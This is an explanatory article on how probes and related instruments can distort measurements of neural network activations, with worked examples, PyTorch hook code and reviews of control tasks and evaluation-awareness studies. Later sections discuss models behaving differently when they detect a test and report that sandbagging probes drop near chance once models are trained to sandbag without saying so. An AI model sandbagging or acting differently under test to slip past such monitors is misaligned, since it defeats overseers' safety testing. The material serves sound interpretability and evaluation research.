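# Controls for probe-induced distortion in measurements of neural network activations

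## What a probe is and how it can distort a measurement

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the numbers that a larger neural network computes while processing it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have used probes to investigate whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs, true statements from false ones, or a test from ordinary use. Measuring with a probe can change the network, so that the researcher measures something that was not there before. Even when the network stays the same, the probe can produce part of the result itself.

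A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using the network's weights (stored numbers that stay the same from one input to the next) and passes a new list to the next layer. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate list for each token position at every layer. The list for a given input, layer and token position is a vector called an activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chat assistants, each layer adds its result to a running total. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other token positions, and another part works on each position separately. Because later layers build on the same total, a change to an activation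 at layer 10 also carries into layer 11 and every layer after it.

Training sets the network's weights. They start out random, so the network produces poor answers, and a formula called the loss measures how poor they are. The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. A model is frozen if its weights stay fixed during the measurement.

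The simplest probe is linear. It takes an activation h and computes

y = Wh + b,

where W and b are the probe's own numbers and have nothing to do with the network's weights. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached classifiers of this form to many layers of image-recognition networks, with one extra step that turns the outputs into probabilities. To fit a probe, a researcher collects activations for inputs whose labels are known, adjusts W and b until the predictions match the labels as well as they can, and then scores the probe on inputs it has not met. For a linear probe with the usual loss this is an easy problem, with no false bottoms for the fitting to get stuck in.

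Take an invented network whose activations have just three numbers, and a probe for whether a sentence is a question. Suppose the fitting settled on W = (0.8, −0.5, 1.0) and b = −0.6. At the last token of one sentence the network computes h = (2.0, 0.4, 0.5), so

y = 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.3.

The probe consists of four numbers and labels a sentence a "question" if the result is above zero. A second sentence gives h = (1.0, 2.0, 0.5), and the same arithmetic gives −0.3, so the probe labels it a statement.

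### Why reading a copy does no harm

Alain and Bengio suggested thinking of probes as thermometers at many points in the network. Probes are, if anything, less intrusive than thermometers, because a thermometer takes a little heat from whatever it touches, while copying a network's activations doesn't change them.

A diagram in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) shows why a probe does not change the network's output. It splits the network into a function f₁, which turns the input x into the activation h, and a function f₂, which turns h into the output f₂(f₁(x)). The probe g computes g(h) on a side branch, and no arrow leads from g back to f₂. Replacing the probe's weights W with random numbers, or deleting the probe, therefore leaves f₂(f₁(x)) unchanged. This follows from the structure of the computation, so it needs no experiment, and it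 holds for a large nonlinear probe as well as for one with only four parameters.

Fitting a probe does not change the network as long as the updates change only W and b. Alain and Bengio blocked the probe's gradient before it reached the network, and marked the block in their diagrams with the symbol for a diode, which lets current flow in only one direction. For a trained network, they suggested a simpler method, which was to run the images through once, save the activations to disk, and fit the probes from the files. They did this for speed (about 100 images a second through the network, against 6,000 a second from the disk), but it also means the network need not be running while the probe learns. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, have this arrangement in mind when they describe probing as a way to study networks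 "without changing their behavior".

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the network and the probe are trained in separate steps, and that the network's original task plays no further part once the researcher has the activations. A high score therefore shows that the property can be recovered from h, but not whether the network uses it. To find out, researchers usually have to alter h rather than just read it.

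### How the independence fails

The argument assumes that probing leaves the network's weights, activations and input unchanged. Common methods can change any of the three.

The weights move when the probe's gradient flows back into the network. The probe's loss L depends on h, and h depends on the network's weights θ, so calculus supplies a gradient for the network too:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂y) · W · (∂h/∂θ).

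Because this gradient includes W, updates along it push the network towards activations that suit this particular probe. Suppose the second sentence above, which scored −0.3, was a question after all. Updates that shift its activation by half of W, from (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) to (1.4, 1.75, 1.0), raise y to about 0.65. The probe now gives the right answer because the network has changed to fit it. This usually happens through fine-tuning, which is further training that updates some or all of a model's weights. Alain and Bengio raised the idea of training a network so that linear classifiers could get no information from certain layers, and remarked that the probes would then no longer be non-invasive.

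Researchers usually access activations through a hook, a piece of code that runs when a layer finishes. According to PyTorch's reference page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a hook can return either nothing or a modified output. If it returns an output, the next layer receives that instead of the layer's own result. A hook that copies an activation can therefore differ by one line from a hook that replaces it. Researchers often replace activations on purpose. In steering, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher adds a chosen vector v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

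The third condition can fail even when the network is unchanged, because activations depend on the input as well as the weights. To collect labelled examples of a concept, researchers often wrap a task in framing text that marks it as an example of that concept. Attention carries information from the framing text to the task's own tokens, so their activations differ from those the task alone would produce. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined this effect in probes meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. The study kept the task text byte-identical and paired each of six wordings that announce a test with each of six that suggest ordinary use. Each of the 36 pairs gave a direction in activation space (the difference between two average activations), and the study scored every direction on the same 400 labelled items. Across four models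 of one family, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another, though both pairs used the same test announcement. Four models are few for a correlation, but only the ordinary-use wording differed between the two results, so a researcher who tried just one pair could have reported either trend as a fact about larger models.

### Perturbation and instrument contribution

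A perturbation is a change the instrument causes in the system being measured, while an instrument contribution is the part of a reading that comes from the instrument itself.

Instruments that change what they measure are an old problem in the science of measurement. *2.3 measurand*, an entry in the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's vocabulary of measurement terms, gives the example of a voltmeter that draws enough current to lower the voltage of the battery under test. If the battery has 9 volts and an internal resistance of 1,000 ohms, a meter with a resistance of 9,000 ohms will show 8.1 volts, which is the correct voltage while the meter is connected. An engineer who knows both resistances can calculate the original 9 volts. A retrained network has no such simple correction, so the practical substitute is to take the same reading on the network as it was before retraining and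 compare.

Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of the network, the data that trained the network, the probe, and the data used to train and test the probe. Researchers then quote the score as if it depended on the network alone. A probe with many parameters can score well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers also run control tasks, which repeat the procedure with labels that carry no information about the property.

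Either kind of error can raise or lower the score, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best linear probe on an untouched network correctly sorts 80 of 100 sentences into questions and statements, and that this is the score the researchers want to measure.

- They fine-tune the network on the question labels. Its activations spread apart and a linear probe now gets 95. Perturbation has raised the score.
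- They fine-tune it with updates that are too large. The updates scramble what was there and the probe gets 60. Perturbation has lowered the score.
- They leave the network alone but use a large probe, and many test sentences also occur in its training set. It gets 92 by memory. The instrument has contributed 12 points.
- They leave the network alone and fit a linear probe on ten sentences. It gets 68. The shortfall of 12 comes from the instrument as well, since the activations are as readable as ever.

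The errors can also cancel. If the probe with the good memory is used on the scrambled network, the score might again be the correct 80. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that a measurement went well. The two fine-tuning lines have real counterparts. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning hid a force law in a network trained on orbits and produced high accuracy on a supernova simulation that the original network had failed to learn.

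Noël's experiment shows how a change to the input can turn into an error in the instrument. The framing text alters activations only in the runs that supply the direction. The 400 scored items and their activations are the same for all 36 wordings, so the wording can affect the scores only through the direction.

What counts as part of the probe and what counts as part of the network also depends on the question. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small, untrained digit-recognition network, and its random layers reduced the error from 8% to 2%. The 2% error is a good measure of how well a linear classifier can get the digit from the activation, but it is not evidence of what the network has learned, because the network had not yet learned anything.

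### Tags that belong to the molecule

Biologists face both problems in a more physical form. They study a protein by attaching a fusion tag, which is another protein or a short peptide. They add the tag's code to the protein's gene, so the cell builds the two as a single molecule. If the tag is fluorescent, biologists can infer the protein's location from the tag's light under a microscope. But the tag folds next to the protein, moves with it and can block whatever it would normally bind. *Fluorescent protein and peptide tags alter condensate formation and dynamics* (2025) lists this obstruction and changes in chemical and surface properties as ways that tags can disturb a protein's folding, interactions, turnover and location. *CyanoTag* (2025) describes a large-scale project to tag proteins in a photosynthetic bacterium. Its 30-kilodalton tag, as heavy as many whole proteins, led in some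 cases to poor growth, a wrong location or a lower amount of the protein, although over 90% of the attempted taggings worked on at least one copy of the gene. Smaller tags can also disrupt proteins. *Localization and function of septins are susceptible to epitope tagging* (2025) found that a small peptide tag called 3HA nearly abolished the function of two yeast proteins, which kept more of their function with some fluorescent tags.

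Probing a frozen model doesn't perturb its computation, because the probe reads a copy of the activations. Any errors come from the probe itself or from the conclusions people draw, so it isn't obvious that biology's experience with molecular tags is relevant to this kind of probing. It is more relevant to methods that retrain the network, overwrite its activations or reword its input, because they take part in the computation much as a tag becomes part of the molecule it labels. The questions for each method are whether it takes part in the computation and what comparison would reveal this if it did.

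The four cases from interpretability range from instruments that only read activations to instruments that retrain the model: linear probes on a frozen network, prompts that label activations, modules and patches that replace activations, and fine-tuning. Three cases from biology follow: the bacterial protein MreB, whose helices turned out to be caused by its tag; the clusters that tagged Clp proteases form in bacteria; and calcium sensors that changed the brain activity they were meant to record. Researchers caught the artefact in all three biology cases, so these cases show how a distortion arises and how people find it, but they are poor evidence of how often one goes unnoticed.

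## Linear probes on a frozen network

Alain and Bengio tried their probes on image classifiers, including a ResNet-50 that other researchers had already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They fitted one probe to predict the class from the raw photographs and one to predict it from the activations after each of 16 blocks of layers. The error rate was 99% on the raw photographs, 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last, and it fell at nearly every step in between. The probes therefore showed that the classes became steadily easier for a linear classifier to separate through the middle of the network, although training had directly required this only of the last layer.

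They also probed networks during training, when the probe's gradient could have leaked into the updates. They suggested blocking the gradient with TensorFlow's stop_gradient function or managing the probe's parameters separately from the network's. Managing them separately takes more care in PyTorch, because PyTorch adds up the gradients from different losses until the program clears them. If the probe's loss sends a gradient into the network and the program doesn't clear it, the network's next update will use it.

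Alain and Bengio also worried about probes that were too large for their data. One location in Inception v3, another image network, produced 426,320 activations per image, and a probe with that many inputs might fit the labels regardless of what the activations contained. They gave each probe a random sample of 1,000 activations from its layer. This kept the probes small, but a probe received a quarter of the activations in a layer with 4,000 and less than 0.3% of those in the widest layer. Part of the difference between two layers' scores could therefore come from the sampling.

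### What the recording code can change

A probe on a frozen network is harmless only if the code that records the activations is harmless too. Here are three PyTorch hooks, which look much alike:

```
def copy(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output.detach().clone())

def replace(module, inputs, output):
    return output + 2.0 * v

def keep_reference(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output.detach())
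```

The `copy` hook only saves a duplicate of the layer's output, while the `replace` hook steers the model by adding 2v to that output. Even a small replacement can change a model's output. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which presents a software library for this kind of work, describes a hook that activates three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth".

The `keep_reference` hook returns nothing and leaves the network's output correct, but it can still save the wrong numbers. The command `detach` blocks the gradient without copying the activation, so the list and the network share memory. Some operations save space by working in place, which means writing their result over their input. Suppose a layer produces h = (1.0, −2.0, 0.5) and the next operation sets negative numbers to zero in place. The list now holds (1.0, 0, 0.5). The invented question probe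 from the previous section, with W = (0.8, −0.5, 1.0) and b = −0.6, gives 0.7 on these numbers instead of the 1.7 it would have given on the real activation. Comparing the network's output with and without the hook won't reveal the mistake, because the output is the same either way. Adding `clone` prevents the mistake by copying the activation before it is overwritten.

A hook can also perturb the network through shared memory. If a researcher centers the activations by subtracting their average in place inside the hook, the next layer reads the altered values even though the hook returned nothing. Checking what a hook returns is therefore not enough to tell whether it leaves the activations unchanged.

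Correct code can also start giving wrong results when the software around it changes. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a case from Hugging Face's transformers library, which many researchers use to run language models. Layers of the Qwen and Llama models used to return a tuple whose first item held the activations. From version 4.54 they returned the activations directly, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code written for the tuple takes the first item to get the activations for every text in the batch. When the same code receives the activations directly, it takes only those for the first text, and Python raises no error.

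Whenever Dumas's library loads a model, it checks that the outputs have the expected shape, that attention probabilities add up to 1, and that an intervention changes the output. These checks caught the tuple problem on the first day. Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that they may miss subtle bugs.

### Why the last digits move

Recording can also alter activations slightly through rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Language models often use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the rounding rule sends it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. So

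(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Each number in an activation comes from a sum, often of thousands of products. The program that computes the sum on a graphics processor, called a kernel, splits it into pieces, adds up each piece and combines the results. Another kernel may split it differently. Changing the batch size, the number of texts the model processes together, can also change the split, because the software picks a kernel to suit the shape of the data. Many kernels reduce the problem by keeping running totals in a 32-bit format and rounding once at the end. In that format the example above gives 258 either way, but the same failure appears at 16,777,216.

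A copying hook doesn't change the order of addition, but researchers often change other things to record activations. They may cut the batch size to leave memory for the saved activations. Dumas explains that reading attention probabilities with nnterp requires switching to a slower implementation of attention, which changes the kernel. Others use the TransformerLens library, which rebuilds each model from scratch to give every part a consistent name. Dumas lists "numerical mismatch" with the original model as a drawback of rebuilding but doesn't quantify it.

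The mismatch could change the label of a sentence that scores close to zero. One rounding in bfloat16 changes a number by at most about 1 part in 256. If that happened to all three numbers in the activation (2.0, 0.4, 0.5), the invented probe's score of 1.3 could move by at most roughly 0.009. Its label would stay the same, but the label of a sentence that scored 0.005 might change. This isn't a bound for a real model, because real activations have thousands of numbers and errors pass from layer to layer. To measure the effect, researchers can decide how large a difference they will accept, then run the same texts through both set-ups and compare the probe's scores.

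### What freezing leaves open

When the code is right and the digits agree, some researchers conclude that whatever the probe finds must belong to the network. Liu (2026) makes this argument in *Probing the Latent World* about V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. Liu froze the network and fitted a module that assigns each activation to the nearest of eight learned points, turning each video into a string of symbols. The mix of symbols differed between pairs of action categories. Because the network was frozen and the module was trained without labels, Liu attributes any structure in the symbols entirely to V-JEPA 2.

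Freezing the network rules out the possibility that it adapted to suit the module. But the module would divide any set of activations into eight groups, even one with no natural groups, so the discreteness comes from the module. Liu acknowledges that the module favours clusters. The differences between categories may not come from V-JEPA 2's training either. Videos of different actions have different pixels, and a network with random weights could preserve some of those differences. Liu's comparison with Gaussian noise shows that the symbols depend on something in the videos, but attributing the differences to training would require a comparison with an untrained copy of the network.

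The effect was also small. Knowing the symbol gave between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the category, out of the 3 bits that eight symbols can carry. When an effect is this small, it matters a good deal how much information an untrained network's symbols would have given.

### Random labels for words

Control tasks address a different worry, that the probe has learned the answers by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, with an experiment on ELMo, a 2018 language model. The probe predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

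1. They fitted a probe on ELMo's activations for newspaper sentences that already had correct tags, and measured its accuracy on other sentences.
2. They drew a random tag for each distinct word. "Cat" might become a past-tense verb, and it kept that tag wherever it appeared. Common tags came up more often in the draw, so the random tags had about the same frequencies as the real ones.
3. They fitted a new probe of the same design to the random tags, using the same activations.
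4. They subtracted the second accuracy from the first and called the difference selectivity.

No rule of grammar connects a word to its random tag, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising its tag. It can't do this for words that were absent from training. Apart from correct guesses by chance, its score therefore can't exceed the share of words in the test sentences that also appeared in training.

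The results, in per cent, compare linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer, which adds a nonlinear step between activation and answer. The last two rows show versions that Hewitt and Liang restricted by reducing the activation to ten numbers before the probe computes its answer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
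| Linear, restricted to ten numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of ten units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. Results on the random tags show that the larger probe can memorise far more, so its extra tenth of a point is weak evidence that it found anything more in ELMo. The restricted probes lost almost no accuracy, so the usual sizes were much larger than the task required. Dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random parts of a probe during training, did not reliably help. With 40% dropout, the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

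The case for large probes was weaker on a second task, which was to predict, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. In the control version, each distinct word was randomly assigned one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the control. A simpler probe, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% and 82.4%. The larger probe's 3.3-point lead on real grammar may mean that it found something the simpler one missed, but it could have memorised so much that its score can't show whether it did.

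Selectivity subtracts 71.2 points from the linear probe's 97.2. Those 71.2 points measure how much the probe can memorise when memory is the only way to succeed. A probe on the real tags may use memory much less, because the real tags follow patterns that carry over to new words. Selectivity therefore can't be treated as the probe's score with the contribution of memory removed.

Selectivity was more useful for comparing layers. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of linear probe on each of ELMo's two main layers and on an untrained network given ELMo's basic word vectors. Accuracy was 97.2% on the first layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on the untrained network, while selectivity was 26.0, 31.4 and 20.6. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer seems to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network scored well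 largely by recognising individual words, most of which have a usual tag. Words are harder to recognise in the second layer, so a probe there must rely more on other information.

### Is memory the right thing to control?

Some researchers think small probes are the wrong remedy. According to Spiridonov and colleagues, Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for using the most powerful probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in the activations. On this view, the linear probe's low score is an error caused by the probe, and researchers who choose probes for their selectivity may be choosing those that miss the most information.

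The trouble is that a perfect probe would say little about the layer. If a network computes a later activation h₂ entirely from an earlier one h₁, then for any class C

I(C; h₂) ≤ I(C; h₁),

where I, the mutual information, is the amount that knowing one thing reveals about the other. Alain and Bengio used this inequality to point out that a network never adds information about the class as it goes deeper. A perfect probe would therefore do at least as well on the raw photograph as on any layer of ResNet-50. The fall in error from 99% to 31% reflects how easily a linear classifier can use the information, which is a different quantity. They compared a picture of a lion with a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout has at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person on the savannah in time.

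A small probe is a reasonable choice for measuring what information is easy to read from a layer, and its score should come with a description of the probe. A low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. A researcher can test whether the probe's simplicity explains the low score by trying a larger probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did so for small sequence-processing networks. In one set of transformers where the linear probe scored 0.560, a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, so the linear probe's simplicity did not explain the poor result.

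Another answer is to penalise the probe for its complexity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. For example, sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels one by one takes 1,000 bits. A simple probe might take 100 bits to describe and leave 200 bits of corrections, for a total of 300. A probe that has memorised the answers needs few corrections but might take 900 bits to describe, so it saves almost nothing. They tested the method in Hewitt and Liang's set-up, using a large probe with low selectivity, and argued that it removes the need to tune the probe's size.

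*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the control task itself. Its method, which used prompts to get the tags from a language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, the method's selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although the method had looked best in the study's tests on random networks. The study traced the conflict to the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. If that were true, the probe should do equally well on random tags with any activations.

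A linear probe's score on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's results, subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives random-tag scores of 75.7% for the untrained network, 71.2% for ELMo's first layer and 65.2% for its second. The probe had the same design each time, so the ten-point range comes from the activations, particularly how clearly they identify each word. Selectivity therefore reflects both the probe's ability to memorise and a property of the network, and it works best for comparing probes on the same activations. A difference in selectivity between layers needs an explanation like Hewitt and Liang's, based on which words a probe can recognise at each layer.

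Later studies have adapted random-label controls to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The study therefore fitted control probes to labels shuffled among activations at the same position, so that these probes could use position but no other information about the labels. The real probes beat their controls in all 50 cases. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, averaged 0.284 higher for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B.

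*Refit the Probe* swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs. On parity, a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, its control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real ones scored at least 0.9997. This is good evidence against a leak between training and test data. It is weaker evidence about memorization than Hewitt and Liang's version provides, because labels swapped this way have no pattern that carries over to new inputs, so even a probe that could memorize a great deal would score at chance.

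### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network answers a question that random labels can't, namely how much of a score depends on what the network learned. Spiridonov and colleagues used one in their work on image networks. Their probe, which they call a decoder, takes a layer's output and tries to reconstruct the small patch of input that produced it. They scored it by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches),

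so 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. They then gave the layer random weights, fitted a new decoder and subtracted the second score from the first.

The average difference was negative in 10 of 13 trained networks, meaning that training had made the layers' inputs slightly harder to recover. The largest drop was 0.103, in AlexNet. Without the random-weight baseline, a researcher who found an R² near 1 in an early layer could easily have credited training with a result that random weights also produce.

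Layers can also differ widely when the average is near zero. SqueezeNet's average was −0.006, but one type of layer had gained 0.167 and another had lost 0.130. A random network differs from a trained one in many ways, and the effects of these differences can cancel. To separate the effects, Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property at a time from the trained weights to the random ones. In ResNet-50, where the overall difference was −0.003, copying the directions that the weights respond to raised R² by 0.035, while copying the relative strengths of those directions lowered it by 0.021.

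They also fitted decoders to shuffled targets, so that each output was paired with the wrong patch. They had decided beforehand that at least 90% of layers should score below 0.1 on this test, but only 58% did. The average was 0.124 for the widest decoders, and memorization alone hardly explains it, because remembering wrong pairs shouldn't help with new patches. They reported the failure and used the linear decoder for their main results. Switching to the widest decoder left the sign of the trained-minus-random difference unchanged in 18 of 20 cases but typically changed its size by 0.01, so they don't trust effects smaller than that. Four of the 13 averages are that small, including those for ResNet-50 and SqueezeNet.

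The amount of data also matters, because a probe fitted on a different sample would have somewhat different weights. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, derives a condition under which the main directions in a set of activations stay stable from sample to sample. The error in estimating these directions is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many. Huang tested the condition only on artificial data. The condition covers the directions in which activations are largest, so it doesn't guarantee stability for a property that lies along a direction in which they are smaller.

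### What the text gives away

A probe can pass all these tests and still detect the wrong property. For example, researchers may want to know whether a model's training data included a benchmark's questions, because that would inflate the model's score. They can fit a probe to separate questions that may have been in the training data from questions that can't have been. But if the two sets differ in topic or style, the probe can use that difference to separate them without detecting memorization.

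*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) measured this with a second classifier that used nothing the model's layers had computed. The recommended features include short runs of characters, text length, punctuation and word probabilities from an unrelated model. On WikiMIA, a popular test set whose two halves come from different periods, this classifier was about 86% accurate, so a similar score from a probe would be no evidence that the model remembered anything. On two parts of the Pile, a large training corpus with a held-out portion from the same sources, the classifier scored at chance, between 49% and 52%. A probe's success there would be some evidence of memory, but Braun found none with the probes tested.

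Braun found that subtracting the text classifier's score from the probe's can produce false alarms, depending on the classifier's size. In simulations with no memory to find, the false alarm rate was 3% when the classifier had 96 features and 98.8% when it had 1,200. The larger classifier was harder to fit well, so it scored lower and made the probe look better by comparison.

Braun therefore compared how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, and corrected for the text with a placebo. For the placebo, Braun took questions that were not in the model's training data, divided them by some feature of the text and probed the two halves. Any pattern across the layers must then come from the text. The correction worked in simulation but was noisy on real models. On models whose makers had deliberately added benchmark questions to the training data, one of four tests gave p = 0.0075,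 normally a clear finding. Repeating the placebo with other random splits showed that the correction varied more than the random-label results Braun was testing against, and allowing for this raised p to 0.0745. The apparent effect also came from questions that appeared 7 times in the training data, while those that appeared 50 times, where an effect should be stronger, gave nothing significant.

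The position in the text where activations are recorded also matters. Braun recorded them only up to the end of each question. An activation from after the answer can reflect whether the model assigns that answer a high probability, and a probe could use this to predict which questions the model gets right. The probe would then be measuring the inflated score again instead of helping to explain it, as intended.

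Probes that monitor a model's behaviour have a similar weakness. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), sycophancy and bias. In many test examples the behaviour was visible in the text, perhaps because the instructions asked for it or the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Removing the tokens that revealed it lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

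It then trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, barely better than chance, compared with 0.89. The trained models differ from the originals in other ways, so the filtering result is cleaner evidence, but both support the same conclusion. The earlier sandbagging score of 0.89 was a correct measurement of undisturbed activations, but much of the information the probe used was also available in the text.

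## Prompts used to label activations

Hewitt and Liang had sentences whose words were already correctly tagged. Researchers studying whether a model registers that it is being tested have no such labels, because nobody can tell which activations to label "test" by looking at them. They use prompts to label the activations instead, running the model on some prompts that suggest a test and others that suggest ordinary use. They treat the difference between the two sets of activations as evaluation awareness, their term for the model's sense of being tested. They want to measure this because safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved better when it detected a test.

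The usual instrument is a contrast direction. Let a₁ to aₙ be one layer's activations for n test prompts, and b₁ to bₙ those for the matching ordinary prompts. The direction is the average difference:

d = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ).

To score a new text, the researcher uses d as the W of a linear probe, which is computed by subtraction instead of fitting. For example, if each activation had two numbers, and the activations averaged (3, 1) on test prompts and (1, 2) on ordinary prompts, d would be (2, −1). A new text with activation (2, 1) would score 3 and one with activation (1, 2) would score 0, so the first would rank as more test-like.

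Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such directions for Llama-3.3-70B. One of their prompts asks the model whether it knows it is being evaluated and offers the answers (A) Yes and (B) No. The prompt has two versions, one ending with the letter A and the other with B, and the researchers recorded the activation at that final letter. They scored the directions on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark with 400 items labelled as testing or deployment (ordinary use). The best directions from their six sets of prompts had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829.

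Two later studies used the method to compare models and disagreed about whether scores rise with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that scores rose with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and found no such pattern. AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as Gemma 2 models grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and it both rose and fell as Qwen 2.5 models grew. Noël asked how much of such a score comes from the wording of the prompts.

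### Which activations the framing can reach

In models that write text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activation at any layer can't depend on later ones. Framing text placed before a task can therefore change the activation of every task token, but placing it after the task changes none of them, apart from rounding differences.

The two versions of each of Nguyen and colleagues' prompts are identical up to the final letter, so their activations can differ only at that letter. Part of that difference comes from the letters themselves, A or B, and would appear whatever the prompt was about. Nguyen and colleagues balanced A and B across each set of prompts so that this part would cancel.

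A researcher who wants one score per text must combine the activations of its tokens, which is called pooling. Braun writes the two common choices for a text of T tokens as

last token: h_T

mean: (1/T) (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T).

If the framing comes first, the last token usually lies beyond it, and the framing can affect that activation only through attention. The mean also includes the activations of the framing's own words. Suppose two framings have F tokens each and the task has N. The difference between the two means is

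(F·Δf + N·Δt) / (F + N),

where Δf is the average difference between the framings' own tokens and Δt is the average difference that the framings cause in the task's tokens. If the framing comes after the task, Δt is zero and the direction consists entirely of the difference between the framings' words. Framings of unequal length add another complication. An invented task of 50 tokens makes up half the average next to a 50-token framing but only a third next to a 100-token one, so its activations no longer cancel even when they are identical.

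A researcher studying how a test announcement changes the processing of a task should therefore put the announcement first and average over only the task's tokens. Noël put the framings first but averaged over nearly all tokens, including those in the framings, and checked the main geometric result using the last token.

Pooling can also affect which layers seem to carry a signal. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built directions from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, last-token scores had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and were near chance after that. When they averaged over tokens, the middle layers also separated the two classes. Manek built directions at the answer letter but scored texts by averaging over their tokens,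 and warned that a higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean "more test-like".

### Six wordings on each side

Noël paired each of six test announcements with each of six ordinary-use texts. One announcement describes a trial that an oversight team is monitoring. The table gives scores for four Qwen2.5 models when Noël contrasted this announcement with three descriptions of ordinary use. The score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

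| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlations look more dramatic than the scores. In the first row, the score rises by only 0.047 in total. In the last row, the three larger models have nearly the same score, and the strong negative correlation comes from the smallest model's high score. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, ranging from −0.988 to +0.939.

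With four models, random noise could easily produce both signs. Noël calculated that if the noise were symmetric, there would be an 83% chance of all six announcements showing both signs, so the fact that they all did is weak evidence. A better test was to split the scoring items in half and calculate each pair's trend on each half. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for using only half the items. Each pair's trend therefore repeats on new items, but it might not repeat on four other models, since one unusual model can tilt the line.

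Noël reran the design on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlations ranged from −0.622 to +0.999 on Qwen3, where 67% were positive, and from −0.843 to +0.995 on OLMo-2, where 83% were positive. A single pair of framings would usually have given a positive trend in these families, but some pairs would have given a negative one.

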